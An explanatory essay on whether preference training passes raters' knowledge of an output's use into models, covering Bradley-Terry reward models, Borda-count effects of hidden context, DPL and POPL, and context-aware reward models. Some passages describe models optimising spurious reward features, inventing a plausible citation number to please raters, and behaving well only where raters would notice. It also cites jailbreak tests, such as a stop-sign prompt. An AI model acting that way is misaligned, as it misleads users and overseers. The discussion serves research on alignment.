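# Whether preference training passes on raters' knowledge of how an output will be used

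## Preference training and what it means to know an output's use

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which outputs are better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The judgements come from raters, who may be people or models standing in for people. Some raters know what an output is for because they use similar outputs in their own work or have seen the results of using them, while others judge only by reading. Both groups provide the same kind of data, a record of which output they preferred, so it is an open question how much of the first group's knowledge ends up in the model, and in what form.

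A lawyer might rely in court on a summary of an appeal judgment about an eviction. In the judgment, one judge remarked in passing that landlords must always give sixty days' notice, but the appeal was decided on a different point. Summary A states the deciding point, gives its paragraph number, and warns that the remark about notice was not part of the decision. Summary B reads better but says the court held that sixty days' notice is required. Someone who writes summaries for a living but never argues cases could easily prefer B, because it gives the facts, the question and the ruling in the usual order with no caveat interrupting them. The lawyer knows that if she cites B, her opponent will tell the judge that the remark is not binding, and the judge will trust the rest of her argument less. She also knows she will have only seconds to find the right paragraph, so she needs the number that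 A gives.

Her advantage is that she knows the output's use, meaning who uses it after it leaves the model and what they do with it. A producer, someone who makes outputs of this kind, may know this too, and many legal clerks do, but skill at writing summaries doesn't give them that knowledge.

### From examples to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write answers to customers' prompts and to prompts of their own, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls imitation the behaviourist approach, because the model copies conduct that people find desirable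 without considering the user's objective. A model trained on examples like summary B learns to write summaries like B. Examples like A would teach it that paragraph numbers occur in certain places, but the training target doesn't include the lawyer's reason for wanting them.

The contractors next made comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outputs is better. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert examples. This allows people who use the outputs to take part in the training. A trial lawyer with no time or talent for writing summaries can still say within a minute which of two she would rather have.

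OpenAI then fitted a reward model, a model that learns from raters' judgements to give a score to any output. It started from the imitation-trained model, with the last layer replaced so that the network would produce a single number instead of a next word. The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5 and exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 82 per cent of the time. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total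 penalty over all the comparisons as small as it can.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 per cent. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that training aims at. OpenAI therefore had to pick a zero point by convention, and set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average. For the same reason, if every summary of a judgment overlooks a later case that overruled it, the comparisons can rank the summaries but cannot record that all of them would fail in court.

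Chaudhari and colleagues interpret the comparisons as evidence and the reward function as a hypothesis about the objective behind them. On this view, preference training, unlike imitation, is an attempt to uncover what the user wants. This assumes that the objective can be expressed as a numerical score and that a neural network can approximate that score. It also requires the people giving the judgements to have the user's objective in mind. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier application of the method to summaries of Reddit posts, specifies that its reward model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one *as judged by the labellers*.

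In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements in this step. The objective also subtracts a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the imitation-trained version, because the model would otherwise drift towards odd outputs on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

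Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal solution to this trade-off is to multiply each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescale. The result depends heavily on β. If the model was equally likely to write A or B at the start, and the score gap is again 1.5, then with β at 1 the trained model favours A by about 4.5 to 1, the same odds that the formula predicted for the raters. With β at 0.1, it favours A by more than three million to one. Actual training only approaches this ideal, but it can still turn a preference held by most raters into something the model does nearly every time, whatever that preference was based on.

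Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which scores an output as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Training adjusts the model so that these scores fit the raters' comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model thus takes the place of a separate reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) confirms that the training needs neither a separate reward-modelling stage nor reinforcement learning.

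### The user, the maker and the hired labeller

In Plato's *Republic* (601c to 602a), Socrates argues that users know something makers lack. Only the horseman, he says, knows what reins and a bit should be like, not the cobbler and smith who make them or the painter who paints them. Socrates generalises that the excellence of any implement, living thing or action relates solely to its use, so the user knows most about it from experience. A flute player tells the flute maker which flutes play well and what kind to make. The player has knowledge, while the maker has right belief, which he gets from being with someone who knows and having to listen to him. A painter of flutes has neither and copies whatever looks beautiful to the ignorant multitude. McAleer's commentary *Are We There Yet?* notes that "know" has its everyday sense here and that the maker presumably has knowledge of his own, about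 kinds of wood and drying times. In *Politics* III.11, Aristotle answers the objection that only a physician can judge a physician's work by arguing that in some arts the artists are neither the only judges nor the best. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. His claim is narrower than Plato's because it covers only some arts and concerns who should judge, not what the builder comes to believe.

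A model that learns from a user's comparisons is in roughly the flute maker's position, but it receives less information. The player tells the maker which flutes respond, and the maker can presumably ask why, whereas a single comparison conveys only one bit, which of two outputs the user preferred. The lawyer who prefers A may have chosen it for the caveat, the paragraph number or the shorter sentences, and the reward model has to infer which from many such choices. Some of her reasons may also depend on facts the model never receives, such as which judge will hear the case. Information that affects a rater's judgement but isn't given to the model is called hidden context.

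Plato also assumes that the person reporting to the maker plays the flute, but InstructGPT's raters mostly did not use the outputs they judged. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters had not written the prompts and could not see the contexts in which anyone would read a prompt or an answer, so they had to infer from the prompt what its author wanted. OpenAI at first also asked them to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how the outputs would eventually be used. A toxic paragraph does harm in a public chatbot but may do good in the training data of a toxicity detector, and a rater who sees only the paragraph cannot tell which use it will have. OpenAI instead used narrower criteria as measurable proxies for harm, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

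The labellers had some information about how answers would be used. Some prompts included their purpose, and the labellers wrote others themselves to match uses that customers had described when applying for access. But most of what the labellers knew about an answer came from reading it.

The evidence that InstructGPT's training worked comes from hired labellers who could not see how the answers would be used. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on which labellers had supplied the training data. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of labellers left out of the training with 69.6 per cent. That drop is small, given that labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. This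 is good evidence that the labellers shared a taste, but it cannot show whether the customers who used the answers were better served.

### Approved features, beliefs about the use, and the purpose

Suppose now that the raters are trial lawyers, who do know how the summaries will be used, and that after training the model writes summaries like A. The model could have learned quite different things and still produced this good result.

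The model may have learned to produce features that raters tended to reward, whether or not those features serve the output's use. Possible examples are paragraph numbers and cautious wording about what a court decided, both of which a model can produce without any internal representation of a courtroom. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the general danger that a model in training can optimise for spurious correlations in the reward model instead of the intended behaviour. Before human comparisons became common, models rewarded for word overlap with a reference text learned to write disfluent text that scored well. InstructGPT is a milder case. It sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to labellers to reward humility, which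 helps a reader when the answer is in doubt.

The model may instead have acquired beliefs about how its output will be used and what that use requires, whether or not it acts to serve that use. For example, it might represent that the summary will go before a judge and that an opponent will look for overstatement. Much of this could come from pretraining documents, and the raters' comparisons could refine it, for instance by showing which mistakes lawyers forgive. These beliefs are easy to confuse with beliefs about the raters. "A court gives little weight to a passing remark" is about the use, while "lawyers mark down summaries that rely on passing remarks" is about what raters approve of. Both support writing the same summary as long as the lawyers judge correctly.

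A model has learned the purpose of an output when it fits the output to the use itself. The evidence is that its behaviour changes correctly when the use changes, including in cases no rater judged. This definition concerns only the model's behaviour and does not require it to care about lawyers.

Separating these possibilities requires testing the model outside the situation in which the ratings were made. For example, the same judgment could be summarized for the tenant, who wants to know whether she must move out and by when. A model that has learned only the approved features will still supply paragraph numbers and warnings about passing remarks, while one that serves the purpose will put the date first. But putting the date first is weak evidence if raters also judged letters to tenants, because the model may have learned two sets of approved features and a way of telling which applies.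 A more unusual reader would provide better evidence, such as an interpreter who must translate the summary aloud, sentence by sentence, during the hearing. Short sentences and full names matter a good deal to the interpreter, and probably no rater ever rewarded them for that reason.

A case where raters would approve of an output that doesn't serve its intended use can test whether the model acts on its beliefs about that use. Suppose the lawyers rewarded paragraph numbers but had no time to check them, and the model cannot find the right number for one passage. Inventing a plausible number would have pleased the raters, but leaving a gap and pointing it out would help the lawyer in court. If the model invents the number but, when asked, correctly explains that a false reference could make a judge stop trusting the lawyer, it has the right belief about the use and doesn't act on it. So questions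 can reveal what the model believes about the use, but only its outputs can show whether it acts on those beliefs.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that does serve the purpose will still write a bad summary if it is wrong about the court's rules. One way to check is to tell the model the rule and ask for another summary. If it serves the purpose, the new summary should improve in the part the rule affects, while a model that merely reproduces approved features has no particular reason to change. Success is harder to interpret when the model has accurate beliefs about its raters and aims at their approval, since it will behave well wherever it expects them to notice. Tests that distinguish such a model from one that serves the purpose therefore need cases in which the raters would have approved of the wrong thing.

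A model trained on thousands of books about litigation may adapt a summary to its reader even if its training included no lawyer's judgement of summaries. Measuring the effect of the raters' knowledge therefore requires comparing that model with one trained on the raters' comparisons. A better test would compare two copies of a single model, one trained on comparisons by lawyers who argue cases and the other on comparisons of the same summaries by people who have only read the summaries.

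## When raters know the use and the model is not told it

A law centre answers tenants' questions online and asks its housing advisers to compare draft answers. The advisers can open each tenant's file, so they know whether the tenant rents from a private landlord or from the city. The reward model trained on their comparisons receives only the question and the two drafts, so the kind of tenancy is hidden context. Some of what the advisers know still gets into the data, because they would have chosen differently for other tenants. But the reward model has to give each answer a single score, so training must merge judgements made for different uses.

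Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how preference training passes on raters' knowledge of the use. They treat an output's worth as depending on the output and the hidden context, and ask what score a standard reward model will give when it is given only the output. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most readers a little time but may leave a poorer student without the money to attend college.

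### Scoring by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An output's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the outputs in the pool:

Borda(a) = (1/n) × [P(a preferred to b1) + ... + P(a preferred to bn)]

The pool contains n outputs, including a itself, and comparing a with itself counts as one half. Each probability is an average over all the hidden contexts in which raters might compare the two outputs.

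The proof starts from the penalty that training minimises. Raising one output's score slightly changes the penalty in proportion to the gap between the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for that output and its actual win rate. If an output wins more often than predicted, its score is still too low. At the minimum, every output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda count. Against a fixed pool, the predicted win rate rises with the score, so an output with a higher Borda count than another must also have a higher score.

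Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof along these lines and trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates back to Zermelo. They note that the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any output any score. A real reward model is trained on only a few comparisons for each prompt and has to generalise to the rest, so the theorem describes what the training objective favours, which real scores will only approximate.

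Suppose a tenant asks how long she has to appeal against an eviction order. Answer A gives the time limit for private tenancies in one line. Answer B gives the limits for both private and city tenancies, so she must find the one that applies to her. In 70 per cent of uses the tenant rents privately, and A is worth 1.0 to her and B 0.9. In the other 30 per cent she rents from the city, and A is worth 0 and B 0.9. On average, A is worth 0.70 and B 0.90. An adviser who knows the tenancy picks the better answer for that tenant, so A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons. To predict this win rate, the reward model must score A above B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

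Training the language model on these scores amplifies the majority's preference. If the model starts at even odds and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model favours A by about 4,800 to one. As a result, the average worth of its answers falls from 0.80 to 0.70, even though every adviser knew the use and judged correctly.

The comparisons leave out how badly A fails. If A were worth 0.8 to city tenants instead of 0, the advisers would make the same choices, but A would be the better answer on average, at 0.94 against 0.90. No training method could rank the answers correctly in both cases, because the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any procedure that turns unlimited comparisons into scores, some pattern of hidden context makes the scores rank outputs differently from their average worth. Numerical ratings don't have this problem. If the advisers rated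 each answer's worth to the tenant on a common scale, fitting the scores by least squares would recover 0.70 and 0.90.

The example depends on advisers who reliably notice that 1.0 is better than 0.9. If they instead chose with the randomness the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, with these worths as the scores, they would pick A 52 per cent of the time for private tenants and 29 per cent for city tenants. That is 45 per cent overall, so B would get the higher score. People make fewer mistakes about large differences, so their hesitation and errors preserve some information about the size of a difference, and expert raters who never hesitate provide less of it.

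Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons recover the right order when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every output's worth. Raters' moods may fit that condition, but uses fit it poorly because they tend to ruin some outputs and leave others unaffected, as the city tenancy ruins A.

The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Between A and B alone, the Borda counts are 60 and 40 per cent. If the pool also includes answer C, which only gives the court office's telephone number and is worth 0.5 to every tenant, A beats C for private tenants and B beats C for everyone, so A still leads by 63 per cent to 60. If the developer then samples a second version of C with slightly different wording, B moves ahead by 70 per cent to 65, although no adviser has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity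 to near-copies a particular problem for language models, which often produce many phrasings of the same few answers.

Developers sometimes take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. Answer A beats every rival by 70 to 30, so it would come first however many copies of C were added to the pool, and the city tenants would have no effect.

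Borda count takes account of a minority that ranks an answer last, and it tends to favour widely acceptable outputs over divisive ones. This can hurt a specialised use. If few of the comparisons concern courts, a summary that is ideal in court but irritating everywhere else will lose to a bland one. Borda count can also fail to rank the best all-round output first. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three possible queries that a model cannot tell apart. One option is never the best for any single query but has the highest total worth, and Borda count ranks it second.

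Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the pool with two copies of C, the advisers of private tenants could return A to first place by claiming to prefer the telephone number to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward such misreporting. Someone with a strong interest in one use may therefore have reason to give false information about the others.

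### Beliefs and values in the same choice

The law centre's advisers knew for certain how the output would be used. Many raters can only guess the use from the prompt, so their comparisons combine how likely they think each use is with how good each output would be for that use. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) express this as a weighted average in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They calculate one output's overall advantage over another by multiplying its advantage in each possible context by the probability of that context, then adding the results.

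Of the two summaries of an eviction judgment, summary A gives the paragraph number and warns that a judge's remark isn't binding, while summary B reads more smoothly. One rater thinks there is an even chance that a lawyer will use the summary in court. She puts A's advantage at +6 in court and -4 elsewhere, because she thinks the warning will confuse most other readers. A second rater puts the probability of court use at only 0.2. He puts A's advantage at -1 in court, because he thinks a judge would find it slightly fussy, and +1.5 elsewhere, because he thinks students would learn something from it.

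First rater: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (-4) = 1.0

Second rater: 0.2 × (-1) + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.0

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of them will choose A 73 per cent of the time, so their comparisons of these summaries are statistically identical. If they then learn that the summary is going to court, the first rater will choose A more than 99 per cent of the time and the second only 27 per cent. A reward model trained on their earlier choices has no basis for predicting this difference.

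Comparisons of other summaries might separate these two raters, since their values differ in kind. But for any rater, there is another with different beliefs and values who would make the same choice on every pair. A third rater might share the first one's tastes, give court use a probability of 0.2, and care 2.5 times as much as she does about advantages in court and 0.625 times as much about advantages elsewhere. His sum for A over B is 0.2 × 15 - 0.8 × 2.5, which is again 1.0, and their sums will match for every other pair too. If both then learn that 30 per cent of the summaries go to court, the first rater's advantage for A becomes -1.0 and she switches to B, while his becomes +2.75 and he prefers A more strongly. As long as nobody varies or records the use, researchers cannot find out which rater's values the reward model has learned by collecting more comparisons.

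This matters when a model moves from one product to another. A developer may train on comparisons from raters who expected mostly casual readers, then sell the model to law firms. The reward model's scores combine the raters' guesses about who will read the output with their knowledge of what each kind of reader needs, and the developer can't use the scores alone to update the guesses without losing the knowledge.

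Different guesses probably also account for some of the disagreement between raters. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gave evaluators follow-up questions and answers that filled in what an ambiguous query had left out. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases the added context reversed which of two models ranked higher. The gain was modest, so much of the disagreement had other causes or concerned details the added context didn't settle.

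Raters may also hold mistaken beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater with sensible values prefers the cliff road because she wrongly expects the car to drive perfectly. If the car learns that preference but still swerves occasionally, it may go over the edge.

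Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with cliffs, using agents that made a fixed share of their moves at random. Synthetic labellers compared the agents' routes while assuming, correctly or incorrectly, some share of random moves. Agents that made no random moves earned an average return of 7.92 when the labellers assumed none, and 3.47 when the labellers assumed that half the moves would be random. When 30 or 50 per cent of the moves were random, accurate assumptions again gave the best results, but by smaller margins. The pattern failed at 10 per cent, where labellers who wrongly assumed no random moves produced better agents (3.11) than labellers who assumed the correct share (1.47).

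They also tested whether beliefs about ability alter people's choices. Online participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Participants who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. Exclusions removed nearly half of the 259 recruits, leaving 46 people per group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study gives some support to the idea that beliefs about ability affect comparisons, but it does not show how strongly they do so in ordinary labelling.

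A similar mistake could easily affect the summaries. A lawyer who wrongly trusts the model's paragraph numbers will favour summaries that are full of them. The reward model gets the same kind of data whether her preference comes from this error or from accurate knowledge of what a court needs.

### Estimating the missing context

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way for the reward model to register hidden context that nobody had recorded. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each output a range of possible scores with probabilities attached. One version describes the range by a mean and a variance, and the other spreads probability over a set of fixed values. The method predicts a comparison by calculating how often a score drawn from one output's range would exceed a score drawn from the other's. Training adjusts the ranges to make the raters' actual choices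 as probable as possible. Ideally, answer A, which is excellent for some tenants and worthless to others, would get a wide range, and answer B a narrow one.

They tested DPL on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, labellers had chosen the more helpful reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. The combined data didn't record which instruction applied, so the instruction was hidden context for the reward model. DPL detected the conflict between the two instructions. In its mean-and-variance version, the outputs accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when it was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77 per cent when it was trained only on the harm comparisons, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both.

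The practical test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful reply out of a chatbot. One asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each prompt, the experimenters checked whether the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4 per cent of the time. One trained only on the harm labels did so 3.7 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies to innocent prompts. Standard training on both sets of labels gave 25.1 per cent. DPL raised the rate slightly when it scored each reply by the average of its range. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range, at the first percentile, lowered the rate, because replies that some raters would have strongly disliked then scored poorly.

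Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that DPL does not record which high and low scores belong together. Suppose a website shows two answers side by side to tenants, half of whom rent privately and half from the city. Two answers for private tenants help only half of the readers, while one for each group helps everybody. Each answer has the same range of scores, because it is good for half of the readers and useless to the rest, so the ranges cannot show that the second pair is better. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this does little harm when a chatbot gives a single reply. It matters in tasks with several steps, where the same person's preferences apply throughout.

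Their method, POPL, learns a set of complete reward functions, each meant to represent one coherent group of raters. It doesn't require a record of who made which comparison. The algorithm starts with many candidate functions, shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order. At each comparison it discards the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do, until one candidate is left. A new shuffle can select a different candidate because other comparisons come first. The algorithm then randomly changes the selected functions and repeats the process. In an artificial test with two groups of raters who disagreed, POPL produced a suitable function for each group. The experimenters could identify the right one using a set of comparisons only 2 per cent the size of the training set.

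On the same jailbreak test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues scored each reply by its average across the whole set of functions or, to be more cautious, by its 10th percentile.

| Method, trained on the combined labels | Jailbreak rate, average score | Jailbreak rate, cautious score | Accuracy on helpfulness, average and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | none | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4%, 66.4% |
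| DPL, fixed values | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2%, 66.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 15.0% | 66.1%, 65.7% |

Both methods can roughly halve the rate of dangerous mistakes while lowering accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. These figures come from reward models ranking prepared pairs of replies. Neither experiment included training a chatbot and measuring what it wrote.

Cautious scoring suits cases like the tenants' question, where one answer is harmless to everybody. It's less useful to the trial lawyer, because a summary written for court will confuse other readers and so gets a low cautious score even when it will be used in court. DPL can show a developer that raters had different things in mind, but not what those things were. POPL could help more, because a few comparisons from trial lawyers might be enough to select a function that fits them. Someone who knows the use would still have to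 make those comparisons, and the training data would have to include a group of raters with roughly the same needs.

### Stating the context

A simpler approach is to record the use and include it in the reward model's input. Pitis and colleagues split the total error of this approach into the error from guessing the context wrongly and the error in judging outputs once the context is known. If a model judges outputs accurately when it knows the context, most of the remaining work is finding out the context, which a user can often just state. In 2024 it was unclear whether reward models would use the context they were given.

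To find out, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of preference reversals. Each item has one prompt, two replies and two contexts, and the preferred reply changes with the context. Without the context the model can only guess, so its accuracy measures how well it uses the context. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 context-specific judgements. People checked 100 samples for each version of the data and agreed with the intended answer at least 95 per cent of the time.

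One item is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply stresses vitamins and the history of the topping, and the second stresses its profits for pizza restaurants. In one version of the dataset, the context is a criterion, a short statement of the features that count, such as verified nutritional facts. In the other, it's a scenario behind the request, in which a student needs the essay either for a nutrition class or for a national business competition. The scenario states the use, but the reward model has to infer which reply suits it.

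Pitis and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 samples from the reversal data and a general preference dataset. It chose correctly 98.5 per cent of the time with criteria and 96.2 per cent with scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1 and 74.8 per cent, and the reward model they had started from scored 86.7 and 74.9 per cent. Without any context, all three stayed close to 50 per cent. Every model in the test did better with criteria than with scenarios, so applying a stated standard was easier than deducing it from a use.

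The scenarios may also have made the deduction too easy. The nutrition class scenario mentions that the argument should rest on credible nutritional information and historical context, which almost describes the winning reply. A model could match that wording without having learned anything about school essays. A harder scenario would name the class and leave out what the teacher wants.

The trained model's advantage shrank on data from another source. On a set of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, it reached 78.7 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for the model it started from and 64.0 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. In a more extreme test, the models were told that the user was looking for bad examples and that poor replies should score highly. A model that followed this instruction fully would have agreed with people's normal preferences close to zero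 per cent of the time. On ordinary conversations with a chatbot, the starting model agreed with them 65 per cent of the time, the trained model 52 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 39 per cent. So these models took the stated context into account but often still favoured the replies that people would normally prefer.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

These results come from models that are now two or more generations old. Researchers still use the reversal pairs, for example in *MiCRo* (2025), and reward models that read written instructions are now a research area of their own. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as scoring replies by any principle stated in ordinary language, including principles absent from the model's training, and provides a benchmark for it. *RLBFF* (2025) adds a test of 487 pairs in which one reply satisfies a stated principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other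 does not. Principles like this name features of the output, so someone who knows the use must first work out which features it calls for. If she gets that wrong, a reward model that follows her principle perfectly will repeat the error.

A model given facts about the reader must do more of this work itself. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models and general language models a profile of a user and asked which of two replies that user would prefer. The profiles combined answers from the World Values Survey with tastes in style, such as concise or warm writing. The best model scored 42 per cent without a profile and about 75 per cent with the full one, which included some 200 statements about the user's values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent, partly because the study kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under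 the same condition. Still, the models were much less accurate when they had to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones.

The test concerned users' values and tastes rather than their uses for a reply, and it covered fairly small or fast models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But the same difficulty could arise if a law firm gave the reward model a whole case file in which a single line mentions a hearing on Thursday. The model would have to pick out that line and infer that the reader will need paragraph numbers. Ghate and colleagues also found that when a user's values favoured one reply and her taste in style favoured the other, the models tended to follow style. A reward model with this tendency would score the smoother summary, B, higher.

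A reward model can also be given examples of a person's past comparisons instead of a description. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tested this with synthetic preferences and small models. The models could not adapt to new preferences from choices alone, but they could when also given the time each choice took. A quick choice presumably indicates a large difference in worth, which is the information missing from the advisers' comparisons of A and B. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that models that do benefit from such examples seldom change their predictions when the examples' labels are reversed. The usual benchmarks for reward models would not expose either weakness because, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) observes, they mostly test general qualities such as correctness and overlook the user's context.

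*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a different way to build the use into the model, developed for robots. When a stove heats up, people want a robot working nearby to keep farther away. Distance from the stove has become more important, but they care about safety relative to speed exactly as much as before. The method therefore learns this stable preference separately from how much each feature matters in each context. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and twelve people successfully taught it their own preferences in person. For legal summaries, the equivalent would be to learn once how much lawyers mind misleading a reader, and separately how much a missing paragraph number matters in court, in a letter to a tenant or in a student's notes. But a reward model would first have to recognise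 when a summary is likely to mislead, whereas a robot can measure its distance from a stove.

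## Labellers who are told the rule their labels will enforce

Unlike a stranger reading the same drafts, the law centre's advisers knew housing law and knew what each answer was for. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of knowing what a judgement is for by giving the same items to similar crowd workers and changing only the instructions. They asked some workers to report what they saw, and gave others a rule and asked whether the item broke it. Everyone in the second group applied the same rule, so there was none of the hidden context that made the advisers' comparisons hard to combine.

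### Four invented rules

Each rule forbids any item that has at least one of three features.

| Setting | Forbidden features | Context given to a third group |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Could be worn in an office or school |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | Healthy and wholesome |
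| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | Not out of place in small indoor spaces |
| Comments on a forum | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Respectful |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each item under each set of instructions. The feature labellers answered yes or no for each of the three features without seeing the rule. If a labeller reported any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. The verdict labellers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, then marked the features that justified their decision. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

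In all four settings, the verdict labellers found fewer violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The verdict labellers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately. With 20 labellers on each side, ten violations against three is a significant difference, but ten against five is not. The share of items with a significant difference ran from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals. Chance alone could produce the figure for comments, because a test at the 5 per cent level can flag up to 5 per cent of items when nothing has changed. The evidence for comments is therefore a small average shift across the whole set. Significant differences were more common where the feature labellers disagreed among themselves, and reached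 63 per cent for the contentious meals. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so an ordinary collection of photographs would probably show fewer differences.

How the researchers combined the feature labellers' answers might explain part of the gap. Suppose a dog is a borderline case on all three features, and one labeller in five says yes to each. If the answers are independent, 49 per cent of labellers will say yes at least once, and each counts as finding a violation. But this way of combining answers can't easily explain why the verdict labellers also reported the individual features less often. They might have marked features merely to match a verdict they had already given, but when the researchers reversed the order of the questions for a sample of items, the verdicts did not change significantly. Asking whether an item complied with the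 rule, rather than whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference either.

### Knowing the setting without giving a verdict

Only the verdict labellers also knew that the rule concerned an office or school. This could affect their answers, because an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may seem modest for a night out. To check whether knowing the setting explained the gap, a third group answered the feature questions after reading a short description of the setting, given in the last column of the table.

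On average, this group's answers still differed significantly from the verdicts in all four settings, though they should have come close if background information were the cause. For meals and dogs, they did not differ significantly from the answers of labellers who had no context (p = 0.22 and p = 0.08). For comments, the added context increased the share of items that differed from the verdicts, from about 4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

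These results suggest that knowing the setting is not enough to make labellers more lenient. They don't show what is enough, because the verdict labellers differed from the third group in two ways. They had read the rule, and they had to decide whether someone had broken it. A fourth group could have separated these differences by reading the rule, learning that their answers would enforce it, and reporting only the features. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, says in *Study*, MIT News' article about the research, that people would label features differently if they knew that a judgement would depend on them. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment who knew this also gave a verdict.

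Telling the trial lawyer that a summary is for court and asking whether it is clear resembles the third condition. Asking whether she would rely on it in front of a judge is closer to asking for a verdict, and may draw more on what she knows.

### What the classifiers learned

Balagopalan and colleagues next trained image and text classifiers on either the feature labels or the verdict labels, and tested both on new items against the verdict labellers' answers. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where the verdict labellers had found none.

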